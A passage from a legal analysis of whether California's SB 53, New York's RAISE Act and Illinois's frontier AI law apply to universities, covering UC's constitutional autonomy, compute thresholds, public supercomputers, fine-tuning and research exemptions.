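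Read literally, the section would free UC from nearly all state legislation. The courts have not gone that far. In *San Francisco Labor Council v. Regents of the University of California* (1980), the California Supreme Court identified three kinds of state law that can still apply:

- **Appropriations.** The legislature decides how much state money UC receives, and the Regents cannot force it to fund salaries.
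- **General police power laws.** These protect matters such as public health and safety. If they govern private persons and corporations, they can govern UC too.
- **Laws on matters of statewide concern.** A law that regulates public agencies, but not the public generally, can apply to UC if it does not involve the university's internal affairs.

The 1980 case concerned a statute that required the Regents to consider local prevailing wages when setting the pay of certain workers. The court held that the statute fit none of these categories and could not bind UC.

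SB 53 looks most like a general police power law. It is meant to prevent mass deaths and severe property damage, it applies to private developers, and it does not single out UC. The usury law that bound UC in 1976 was also a general law on private conduct. SB 53 fits the category for laws on public agencies less well because it is not aimed at them, though its ban on new local rules about catastrophic AI risk suggests that the legislature considers the subject a statewide matter. The appropriations power matters only for CalCompute, because that part of the act takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

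UC could reply that even general laws do not always apply to it. California's appeal courts rejected an overtime claim in *Kim v. Regents of the University of California* (2000) and a minimum wage claim in *Gomez v. Regents of the University of California* (2021). Private employers must follow both kinds of rule, but the courts treated UC's staff pay as an internal matter. The university could argue that choosing which models to train, and how to supervise the work, is at least as internal as pay.

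This argument fits SB 53's rules on internal governance better than it fits the rest of the law. A model that could help someone make a weapon, or a serious incident involving that model, affects people outside the university. SB 53 also has a severability clause, so if a court strikes down one provision or application, the rest of the law survives. A court could therefore excuse UC from the internal reporting process while still requiring it to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

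Article IX probably would not prevent the legislature from applying most of SB 53 to UC, but the legislature may not have done so. California statutes often "request" that UC do something, or make a duty binding on UC only if the Regents adopt it by resolution. SB 53 has no such clause for its safety duties. The legislature may have thought a general safety law did not need one, or it may not have considered UC as a developer.

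### California State University

The California State University (CSU) is a public system separate from UC. The legislature created it by statute and can change its duties by ordinary legislation, so CSU could not use Article IX, section 9 to resist SB 53.

The legislature could regulate CSU more easily than UC if it named both, but the undefined term "person" is less likely to include CSU. CSU is more clearly a state agency than UC, whose governing corporation has its own place in the constitution. *Krug* also shows that courts are willing to leave CSU out of a statute that regulates employers in general terms.

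### Evidence that lawmakers had companies in mind

The cost estimates for SB 53 weaken the argument that the law covers UC. The Senate floor analysis reproduced by CalMatters gives the Assembly Appropriations Committee's estimates for the Department of Justice, the Government Operations Agency, the Labor Commissioner and the courts. It mentions UC only because running CalCompute might cost the university an "unknown but potentially significant amount." It includes no cost for UC to publish a framework, assess risks or report incidents.

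In *Stone*, Corrigan treated this kind of silence as evidence. Here the committee considered UC but counted only the cost of hosting the cluster. That may be because nobody expected UC to train a frontier model, so the expected cost of compliance was zero whether or not the law covered UC. The estimates also concern an earlier version of the bill, in which the Attorney General received the incident reports.

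Other records also focus on business. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that the bill would require "the largest AI companies" to disclose their safety protocols. The act's findings refer to industry practice and the burden on smaller companies. They mention California's public and private universities as leaders in AI research, not as a source of risk.

The Senate Judiciary Committee saw universities mainly as institutions short of computing power. It explained why California needed CalCompute by quoting a news report that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 specialized chips for all its work, while Meta aimed to acquire 350,000. Lawmakers who thought of universities this way had little reason to decide whether SB 53 should regulate them.

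The confidentiality rules also suggest that the drafters did not expect public universities to be developers. A developer may redact sensitive information from its published documents but must keep the full version for five years. SB 53 exempts certain reports from the California Public Records Act, but the exemption does not mention these retained documents. A private company doesn't need an exemption because the act does not apply to it. UC is subject to the act and would have to find an exemption elsewhere, a problem the drafters would probably have dealt with if they had expected SB 53 to cover public universities.

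The September 2025 floor analysis includes UC in its list of the bill's supporters. UC may have believed that the law did not cover it, or it may have wanted CalCompute and considered the duties acceptable. An organization that expected a serious new burden would normally have asked for an exemption, but the list does not give UC's reasons.

### Official guidance and the review of the definitions

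No state agency appears to have said publicly whether a public university can be a frontier developer. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES page where developers submit reports, repeats the legislature's praise for public and private universities, but that praise is background to the law and does not establish whether universities have to report.

The next official statement may come from the California Department of Technology, which is reviewing the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." Its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on each definition until the end of May 2026. The page repeats the statutory wording without explaining "person." The department says it may publish the responses with the names of those who sent them, so a comment from UC could reveal how the university reads the law.

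The department's first report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, California's register of agency reports showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

"Person" is not one of the three terms under review, but the department could address it by recommending a clearer definition of "frontier developer." It has reason to do so because its instructions require it to consider how easily a person can tell, before training a model, whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Neither UC nor anyone else can currently be sure whether the law applies to UC.

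An earlier version of the bill would have allowed a faster solution by letting the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. Such a regulation could have included or excluded public universities. In September 2025 the legislature replaced that power with the department's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this and several other changes to opponents' concerns.

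### Which reading is more persuasive?

The narrower reading is probably better for a model that UC trains for research. The argument for coverage depends heavily on a missing definition, but the bill's origins in the Labor Code could explain that omission without any intent to cover UC. The cost estimates and public statements about the bill suggest that it was aimed at private companies. The ruling that UC is not a "person" under the unfair competition law also supports the narrower reading.

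None of this is conclusive. If a court found the legislature's intent unclear, it would consider whether applying SB 53 to UC would infringe sovereign powers. SB 53's duties are light, which helps the argument for coverage. The usury case suggests that this argument would be much stronger if UC sold access to its model. UC's constitutional autonomy might still protect it from some of the rules on internal management, but probably not from the duties to publish basic facts and report serious incidents.

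## The argument that no public body trains models large enough to matter

Many people would assume that no public university will ever train a frontier model, in which case it matters little whether a public university is a "person". Training with 10^26 operations takes the resources of the richest AI companies, while university researchers usually share a few hundred or a few thousand chips. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed to this gap when it compared Stanford's 68 chips with Meta's 350,000.

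No public body is known to have trained a model above the threshold, but some may be able to. The largest federal computers could in theory pass it in about two months, and a university with enough money could rent the chips.

### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

Nvidia's H100 chip, commonly used for AI training since 2023, is a convenient unit of computing capacity. Nvidia rates it at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so a well-run job might achieve 40% of that rate, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

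At that speed, 10^26 operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, which is about 69 million hours. Dividing the work among more chips gives these times:

- 1,000 chips would need about eight years.
- 10,000 chips would need about 290 days.
- 100,000 chips would need about 29 days.

Renting an H100 typically cost $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. At those prices the run would cost between $139 million and $208 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

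These sums are large for a research project but not for a big university system. At $2 an hour, the cost would be about a quarter of 1% of UC's annual revenue. Under both laws, the test is how much computing power a person "has used," not who owns the machine, so a university could become a frontier developer by renting chips, even if its own cluster is small.

The estimates also depend on the type of arithmetic. The laws count "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. An H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a developer that trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic could reach the threshold in little more than half the time and cost.

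### How long would current public machines take?

The table applies the same 40% assumption to each machine's 16-bit speed and supposes that one training run uses the whole machine. The chip counts for the existing federal machines are the laboratories' published figures.

| Machine | Location | AI chips | Estimated time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Beta | University at Buffalo, New York | 288 Nvidia B200 | 4,020 days (11 years) |
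| Perlmutter | Berkeley Lab, California | 7,168 Nvidia A100 | 1,290 days (3.5 years) |
| Horizon | University of Texas at Austin | 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 290 days |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 66 days |
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, Illinois | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 54 days |
| Planned national center | Argonne National Laboratory, Illinois | 100,000 Nvidia, model not announced | 12 days, if as fast as Horizon's chips |

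Horizon opened to its first users in November 2026. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) gives its speed as 20 exaFLOPS (20 × 10^18 operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 5 × 10^15 per chip, twice Nvidia's rating for ordinary calculations. The 20 exaFLOPS figure probably assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the arithmetic. Most training runs do not use it, so the table halves the figure to 10 exaFLOPS. If the full figure were achievable, Horizon would need about 145 days.

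The university that hosts Horizon has nearly 5,500 GPUs (the chips used for AI) in all, which Yarbrough describes as the highest concentration of computing power at any US university. Horizon now ranks 24th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Five months earlier, the top-ranked academic machine in the country was VISION at Texas A&M (2026), in 66th place. The list ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI, so it is only a rough guide to how fast they could train a model.

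### Empire AI

Empire AI's newest system, Beta, has about one-fourteenth as many chips as Horizon, although Governor Hochul called Beta the most powerful academic AI research computer in the country. Beta cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026, according to UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026).

UBNow also reports that Beta has 11 times the training capacity of Alpha, the consortium's first system. Alpha started with 104 H100s, so Beta would be equivalent to about 1,140 H100s. Even at that capacity, Beta would need about seven years to reach the threshold.

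The consortium's usage figures lead to a similar estimate. Empire AI measures usage in service units, each equal to one hour on one of Alpha's chips, most of which are H100s. Alpha and Beta together supply 6.3 million units a year, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*, which also lists the chips in each system. Training a frontier model would take about 69 million units, or 11 years of both systems' full supply.

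No single project could come close to that. An approved Columbia project can initially request up to 2,000 units, about 1/35,000 of what a frontier model needs. Columbia itself, like each member institution, receives 700,000 units a year, so it would have to save its whole allocation for 99 years. At Empire AI's rate of $0.50 per unit, the full run would cost only $35 million, but that rate is an internal charge, and no one could buy so much computing at that price.

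The next phase, Gamma, could change this. Officials broke ground on its building in November 2026 and expect it to operate from late summer 2028, according to the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026). If the consortium spent its total budget of $500 million at Beta's price per chip, it could buy about 3,600 chips, which would need about 320 days to reach the threshold. Newer chips will probably provide more computing power per dollar, but the budget also has to cover the building and the earlier phases.

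### The federal machines

El Capitan and Aurora are the clearest exceptions to the claim that public computers are too small. The estimates for them are optimistic because both were designed largely for scientific simulation, and a long AI training run might use their chips less efficiently. At 20% utilization, El Capitan would need about 133 days and Aurora about 108, which are still practical lengths for a training run.

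The more serious obstacle is that the machines are needed for other work. Livermore uses El Capitan mainly for classified simulations of nuclear weapons, and Aurora serves many scientific projects at once. Dedicating either machine to training one language model for months would be a major policy decision. The threshold also applies to each model separately, so the computing used by a thousand small projects on one machine is not counted together.

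However, the federal government is building computers with AI in mind. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux, an Energy Department machine, entered the list at number 14 in November 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, plans two more machines at Los Alamos with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026). In October 2025, Nvidia announced that Argonne would get Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell chips. If Equinox matched Horizon's performance per chip, it would need about 116 days.

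Argonne's planned national center would be far larger. In July 2026, the laboratory asked companies and universities how they might help build and use a facility on the scale of 100,000 GPUs (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Argonne estimates that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. Such a center could train a frontier model in under two weeks, but it has not been built and may never reach that size.

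Whether a state could regulate these machines is a separate question, and so is who would count as the developer if a company trained a model on one of them.

### The largest models that public bodies have trained

The models public institutions have released are well below the threshold. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from.

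Apertus is one of the largest models trained by public bodies. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or about one-sixteenth of the threshold. Training Falcon 180B, which a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations.

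An earlier project, BLOOM, is closer to how academic research usually works. Hundreds of researchers from many institutions trained it in 2022 on a French public supercomputer. It has 176 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Apertus, but was trained on only 366 billion tokens. The training took 3.9 × 10^23 operations, about 0.4% of the threshold.

None of these institutions is in the United States, and American public universities and laboratories do not appear to have released a general-purpose model on the scale of Apertus. This comparison would not include a classified model, so the evidence is better for universities than for weapons laboratories.

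California's public colleges are also considering running their own AI. The community college system has asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, and UC is considering something similar but hasn't formally proposed it, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). Even if the colleges spent all $21 million renting H100s at $2 an hour, they would get only about 15% of the computing needed to train a frontier model. They are more likely to run or adapt models that others have trained.

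### A lower threshold would change the answer

The mootness argument depends heavily on the compute threshold in the statute. AB 1, the pending California bill, would lower it to 10^25 operations and so cut every training time in the table to a tenth. Horizon could then train a frontier model in 29 days, Perlmutter in about four months and Empire AI Beta in 13 months. The rental cost at $2 an hour would fall to about $14 million, which a large research grant could cover.

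Apertus would still fall short, at 63% of the lower threshold. But a public university could pass it by using about 1.6 times as much computing, for example by training a model of the same size on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The dispute about the word "person" could therefore affect real projects at a threshold of 10^25, even though it has no practical effect at 10^26.

### Could light fine-tuning make a university a frontier developer?

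A university could also end up with a frontier model without training one from scratch. Many companies release "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. If one of these models took more than 10^26 operations to train, even a small research group could produce a modified version of it.

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train an open-weight model, and a university laboratory fine-tunes it on medical questions using 64 H100s for a week. The laboratory's own work takes about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, or about 0.015% of the threshold.

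The fine-tuned model is probably a frontier model, because the computing power used in the original training run counts toward its total and neither law requires one organization to have done all the training. It is less clear whether the university is a frontier developer. To be one, it must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the "technical specifications" in the definition of frontier model.

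On the broad reading, the university is covered. Under the specifications, the original run counts, so one could argue that the company's 2 × 10^26 operations count toward the university's total. This reading also has a safety rationale, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards or give it dangerous new skills at very little cost. If only the original developer has duties, nobody has to publish a transparency report for the modified version.

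The narrow reading is that the university is not covered, because the company used nearly all of the computing power. On this reading, the rule about the original run determines which operations count toward the model's total, and "the person has used" means that only the operations the university was responsible for count toward whether it is covered.

The narrow reading fits the text better. If somebody else's training run counted, as it does on the broad reading, anyone who had finished training a frontier model would automatically pass the second compute test, and the words "has used" would be redundant. Only "or intends to use" would still matter, for training that had just begun.

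California's law, as reproduced in AGORA, also requires the Department of Technology to keep the definition of "frontier developer" aimed at developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development. A laboratory that spends a week adjusting a downloaded model is not at the frontier in that sense. The requirement concerns future recommendations, so it is only indirect evidence of what the current definition means.

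The broad reading would also have odd results. A student who fine-tuned a large enough model on one chip would become a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report when posting the result online. If UC is a "person" and the student was working for it, the same project would make UC a large frontier developer, which would need a full frontier AI framework. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so it is hard to see why it would have wanted these results.

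### A gap in the narrow reading

The narrow reading has a weakness when two organizations each do a large part of the training. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a university added 6.5 × 10^25 operations of further training, the total would be 1.03 × 10^26, making the result a frontier model. Horizon could do the university's share in a little over six months.

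On the narrow reading, neither organization would be a frontier developer because of that model, since neither used 10^26 operations on it, and nobody would have to report on a frontier model. A court might want to count the original run because the university knowingly took the model past the threshold, but it would then have to do the same for the university that fine-tuned for a week, since the definition does not distinguish between them. The legislature could close the gap more neatly by setting a separate, lower threshold for substantial modifications.

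### Which open-weight models are above the threshold?

The light fine-tuning problem arises only if training the downloaded model took more than 10^26 operations, and most well-known open-weight models with published training details fall below that threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is at 38% of it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is at about 3%. It has 671 billion parameters, but the compute estimate depends on how many are used for each token, which is only 37 billion. A model that used 100 billion parameters per token would need about 167 trillion tokens of initial training to pass the threshold.

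The clearest candidate is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The research group Epoch AI has estimated its training compute at several times the threshold, and Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would make the model open in about six months. A university that downloaded and fine-tuned a model of that size would have to consider whether the laws apply to it. However, developers often do not publish their training compute, so a university may not be able to tell whether a downloaded model is above the threshold.

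## Whether academic research should be exempt

New York's RAISE Act exempts academic research, but California's SB 53 does not. If a university trained a model above the threshold, its duties could depend on which state it was in and, in New York, on what it later did with the model.

The exemptions are in section 1426 of the General Business Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026). The first exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" from the whole law, but only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models." The second exempts the Empire AI consortium and institute without that limit.

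### What the exemption for universities covers

Most of the wording in the first exemption narrows it:

- "Accredited colleges and universities" leaves out other research bodies. The Flatiron Institute, a private research center in Manhattan, is not a college and would not qualify.
- "In New York state" leaves out universities elsewhere, even if people in New York use their models.
- "To the extent" ties the exemption to what the university is doing, so it could be exempt for one project and covered for another.
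- "Regarding artificial intelligence models" may leave out research that only uses AI. A university that trained a frontier model to study how such models deceive people would clearly qualify. If it trained one to help its chemists design catalysts, the research would arguably be about chemistry.

The law does not define "academic research." The new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, so it could define the term before any dispute reaches a court.

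The exemption matters most to private universities such as Columbia, Cornell and New York University (NYU). Without it, each would become a large frontier developer with its first frontier model, as Stanford would in California. SUNY and CUNY, as government bodies, probably fall outside the law anyway. Cornell is a private university that runs several colleges on the state's behalf, so for research, the exemption avoids a dispute over which part of the university trained the model.

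### Four kinds of project

Suppose NYU trains a frontier model, publishes a paper about it and posts the weights online. Posting the weights counts as deploying the model, so a company that did the same would have to publish a transparency report. NYU is probably exempt because publication is a normal part of academic research, and other researchers may need the weights to check the results. The phrase "to the extent" could be read to exempt the experiments but cover the public release, though that seems strained if the weights simply accompany a paper. The argument would be stronger if NYU also ran a public chatbot on the model.

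If NYU is exempt, there may be nobody who has to report on the model. On the better reading of the definition, people who download it and fine-tune it lightly are not frontier developers.

Licensing a model to a company is harder to describe as research. Suppose Columbia trains a model for a study and then lets a software company build a product on it for royalties. The license makes the model available to a third party for a commercial purpose, so Columbia would probably have to publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. It would also need a frontier AI framework and a current registration. Columbia could still argue that the original training was exempt, which would help if the Attorney General claimed that the university should have registered before training began.

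An outright sale could leave nobody responsible for the model. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, anyone who acquired all the rights to a frontier model would have become the large developer. The amended law dropped that rule, and its definition of frontier developer covers only people who train a model or start to. Columbia might have to file a report at the time of the sale, but the buyer would have no obligations unless it did enough further training.

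Two law firms disagreed about what the old rule meant for universities. Jones Walker, in the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), wrote that a university would lose its exemption if it later transferred its rights to a commercial entity. Baker McKenzie read the rule as moving the duties to the recipient, which is closer to the bill's wording. Neither reading has a clear basis in the current law.

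The exemption does not extend to a university's industry partners. Suppose Cornell researchers and engineers from an AI company train a model together. Cornell is exempt if its part of the work is academic research, but the company has the same obligations it would have had alone. The project itself might also be a developer, because New York's definition of "person" includes a "joint venture" and a "group of persons acting in concert." A joint venture could not use the exemption because it is not an accredited university.

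Private universities outside New York could have duties under the RAISE Act that universities in the state do not. If the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a private university, trained a frontier model and people in New York used it, the act could apply because the model would be operating partly in the state. MIT is not a university in New York, so it would be a large frontier developer and would have duties for research that Columbia could do without any. An out-of-state university with a campus in New York City would have a better claim to the exemption, at least for work done there. The University of Texas would probably have no duties under the act, because it is a public body and so is unlikely to be a "person."

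MIT might challenge this difference under the US Constitution, which generally prevents states from favoring their own residents and institutions in interstate commerce. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the US Supreme Court applied that rule to nonprofits. It struck down a Maine property tax exemption that gave little or nothing to charities serving mainly people from other states. New York would need a good reason for treating Columbia and MIT differently, and no reason is obvious for a law about catastrophic risk. If MIT won, the court could extend the exemption to all universities or remove it.

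### How the exemption changed

The university exemption predates most of the current law. The New York State Senate's copy of an earlier print of the bill, S. 6953-A, already provided that accredited colleges and universities were not "large developers" insofar as they did academic research. A reader's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* quotes a second exclusion from an earlier version, which excused universities from duties that would have applied to anyone who set out to train a large enough model. The bill that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), does not contain this second exclusion.

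The 2026 amendment, which the New York State Assembly published as bill A. 9449, changed the exemption in several ways.

| Feature | June 2025 bill | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the university clause | Inside the definition of "large developer" | In a separate section of exceptions |
| Universities covered | Any accredited college or university | Accredited ones "in New York state" |
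| Work covered | Academic research | Academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models" |
| Empire AI | Not mentioned | Consortium and institute both exempt |
| Transfer of all rights in a model | The recipient becomes the large developer | No rule |

Moving the clause widened the exemption. The June 2025 bill put duties only on large developers, so a university that did not count as a large developer had no duties. The amended law also puts duties on smaller developers. If the clause had stayed in the definition of "large frontier developer," universities would still have had to publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents.

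The other changes to the clause made it narrower. Under the June bill, MIT would have had the same exemption as Columbia, and a chemistry project would have qualified more easily. The bill's findings do not explain either change.

The exemption also survived a rewrite that could have removed it. Governor Hochul first proposed replacing the entire bill with SB 53's language, nearly unchanged, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Legislative leaders then negotiated a stronger version (City & State, 2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes the compromise as mostly California's text, with several provisions kept from the June bill. The university exemption appears to be one of them, although nobody seems to have said publicly which side asked for it.

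### Why Empire AI has its own exemption

The earliest version that names Empire AI appears to be A. 9449 as printed on 6 January 2026, in the New York State Senate's copy. The June bill does not mention Empire AI, so the project's exemption was probably negotiated around the time of the December signing. The wording did not change before the amendment became law in March.

The findings in A. 9449 praise New York's universities but give no reason for exempting Empire AI. There are at least two plausible reasons. The first is that the university exemption would not have protected the consortium, which is a not-for-profit corporation under the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), not an accredited college.

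The other reason is political. Empire AI is one of Hochul's projects, and critics had cited it in arguing against the bill. Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, wrote in *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law* (amNY) that the academic exemption was too ambiguous to protect partnerships between universities and companies, and that this ambiguity threatened Empire AI's success. Naming the project in the law answered part of that criticism.

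The Empire AI exemption is broader than the one for universities because it is not limited to research. If the consortium trained a model and licensed it to a company, the law would still not apply to the consortium. But the exemption does not mention the consortium's member universities or anyone else who uses its computers. Columbia would have to rely on the university exemption for its own work on them, and a startup using them would have no exemption.

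### The campaign over research partnerships

The universities' part in the campaign against the RAISE Act is not entirely clear. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, reported that the AI Alliance had probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. The advertisements began on 23 November 2025 and may have reached more than two million people. The AI Alliance is a group of technology companies and research institutions whose members include Meta and IBM, as well as NYU, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and several other universities.

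They argued that the bill would stifle job growth, and the text Field quotes does not mention research partnerships. Field described the universities as "inadvertently" part of the campaign and asked whether they knew about it, but none answered before publication. NYU's and Cornell's membership therefore does not show that they opposed the bill, especially since the bill already exempted their research.

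In a letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) warned that leading AI companies would have to limit their research in New York. On its web page *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses away*, it added that companies might end collaborations with academics in the state. On this view, exempting universities is not enough, because academic AI research depends on companies' models, money and staff.

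Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a related argument against SB 1047 in *Fortune* in August 2024. She warned that the bill would hurt academics who would never train a model large enough to be covered, because companies would be less willing to release the open models that researchers and students use.

This argument was stronger against those bills than it is against the current laws, which mainly require disclosure. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act banned the deployment of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set much higher penalties than the amended law. A company might well have hesitated to release an open model under either bill, because it could not control what other people did with the model.

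Some of the criticism was also overstated at the time. The AI Alliance claimed on its page that the June bill would regulate developers who spent more than $5 million on a model derived from a frontier model. The bill did count such a model as a frontier model, but a developer counted as large only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Miller suggested that models might have to wait for government approval, which the bill did not require.

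The claim about companies leaving New York is hard to reconcile with the law's scope. A company that sells a frontier model nationwide would have to comply with the RAISE Act even if it ended a project with Columbia, because the model operates partly in New York. The concern is more realistic for a model that a company uses only internally, in another state. If the company trained or tested part of that model with academics in New York, the collaboration might be the only reason the law applied.

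### Does it matter who trained the model?

The main objection to a research exemption is that a model's danger does not depend on who trained it. The AI Alliance made this point when it wrote that the exemption "does not address safety concerns that academic-produced models might pose." It was criticizing the bill as a whole, so it would not necessarily support regulating universities, but the point is fair.

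The objection is stronger because academics often publish their model weights so that others can check and build on their work, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Universities may also find it harder to protect unreleased weights, because students and visiting researchers come and go. Other safety laws do not always exempt academics. For example, federal rules on especially dangerous pathogens apply to university laboratories as well as private ones.

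Supporters of an exemption could answer that those rules cover materials already known to be dangerous, whereas the frontier AI laws cover any general-purpose model trained with enough computing power. In its letter, the AI Alliance called computing power a "bad proxy for actual risk," because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. If the Alliance is right, the laws would sometimes burden a harmless research model. But the same criticism applies to companies' models, so it supports changing the threshold rather than exempting academic research.

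The practical case for an exemption is that research groups lack compliance staff. But a university that could afford to rent enough chips to pass the current threshold could presumably also afford to write a transparency report. This reply is weaker if the research group got free time on a public supercomputer. The group could then train a very large model on a small budget and still have to produce a full frontier AI framework, because the law would count its university's revenue.

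Another view is that academics do not need an exemption because the threshold already protects them. Responding to claims that the RAISE Act would hurt New York's 9,000 startups, Mowshowitz wrote that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything. Nearly all university research groups would not have to do anything either. In *AI Safety Newsletter #57*, the nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety stressed that the June bill regulated only the largest developers and noted its separate exemption for academic research.

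If the threshold protects academics, the exemption currently does little good or harm. It would matter much more at a lower threshold, such as the one AB 1 proposes for California. More research groups would then need the exemption, but exempting them would also leave a larger number of powerful models without scrutiny.

A legislature could treat these concerns separately by exempting research from only some of the duties. Incident reporting requires nothing of a university until a serious incident happens, and a basic transparency report is short. The framework, the regular summaries of internal risk and New York's registration fee are more burdensome. New York exempts qualifying research from all of these duties, while California exempts it from none.

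### Illinois takes a different approach

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act uses New York's definition of "person" but not its research exemption. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York.

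The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, like New York's law, ends its definition of "person" with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert." The argument that excludes SUNY should therefore also exclude the University of Illinois, which is public. Private universities such as Northwestern and the University of Chicago are "persons," and the act appears to contain no exemption for them.

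| Question | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law define "person"? | No | Yes, by listing nongovernmental bodies | Yes, in nearly the same words |
| Are the state's public universities covered? | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not |
| Are the state's private universities covered? | Yes | Yes, except for academic research on AI models | Yes |
| Is giving outsiders a model mainly to research it a deployment? | Possibly | Possibly | No |

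The last row describes a small concession to research. Under all three laws, a developer does not "deploy" a model by sharing it mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it. Illinois adds "researching" to that list. Northwestern could therefore send a frontier model to scientists elsewhere to study without publishing a transparency report. It might also argue that posting the weights under a research-only license qualifies, but that purpose would be harder to show if anyone could download them.

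The Illinois rule depends on what the recipient will do with the model, so it helps companies as much as universities. It leaves the other duties in place, so Northwestern would still have to report serious incidents and, because of its revenue, publish a frontier AI framework from 2028. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so a private university there would have heavier duties than one in California.

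Illinois also defines "frontier developer" a little differently, which could matter to universities that fine-tune other people's models. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications," but omits the phrase "the person has used." That phrase is the best textual basis for arguing that a university does not become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning a very large model. The Illinois wording still seems to refer to the computing used in the person's own training, but less explicitly.

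## Who is the developer on a shared public computer

Several institutions often share a public AI cluster. One may own the machines, another may run them, a government may pay for them, and researchers from elsewhere may train the models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on the person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Neither law imposes duties on the owner or operator of the cluster.

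If a Stanford team trained a frontier model on a cluster that UC owned, Stanford would therefore be the developer. UC would not have to report on the model or ask what the team was doing. Likewise, a company that rents chips from a commercial cloud provider is the developer of whatever it trains on them.

### How to tell who trained a model

A research group that chooses the data, starts the training run and keeps the resulting weights has clearly trained the model. A host that supplies electricity and replaces broken chips has not trained the model in any ordinary sense, even though the training runs on its machines.

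The more natural reading of "initiated" is that it refers to a training run that has begun but not finished, although the word could be stretched to cover a government that funds a project. A state that pays for a cluster does not become the developer of every model trained there.

The developer is harder to identify when the cluster's staff help with the work. If engineers run a job on a research group's instructions, the group is still the developer, just as a company is when contractors write its code. If the engineers design and train the model themselves and then hand it to a university, their employer is more likely to be the developer.

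UC has discussed such a division of labor. At an April 2026 meeting, Mandy Terrill, who oversees research computing at UC San Francisco, suggested that technology companies could build a system while UC provided the data and the training, according to the UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). UC would then train the models, and the companies would only supply the system.

Joint training could leave nobody responsible in California, as could a university's heavy retraining of a company's model. CSU is having "initial conversations" with UC and the community colleges about working together on AI, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). If three institutions each contributed 4 × 10^25 operations to one model, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would be enough for a frontier model, but no institution would have used enough on its own. The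 affiliate rule would not change this, because it combines the revenues of related bodies, not their computing power.

A court could avoid this result by treating each partner as having used all the computing power in a run they planned together. Under New York's law, a court could do so more directly, because a group of persons acting together can itself be a "person" and therefore the developer. However, SUNY and CUNY are probably not "persons," so a project between those two would not be a group of persons either.

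### SB 1047 would have regulated some hosts

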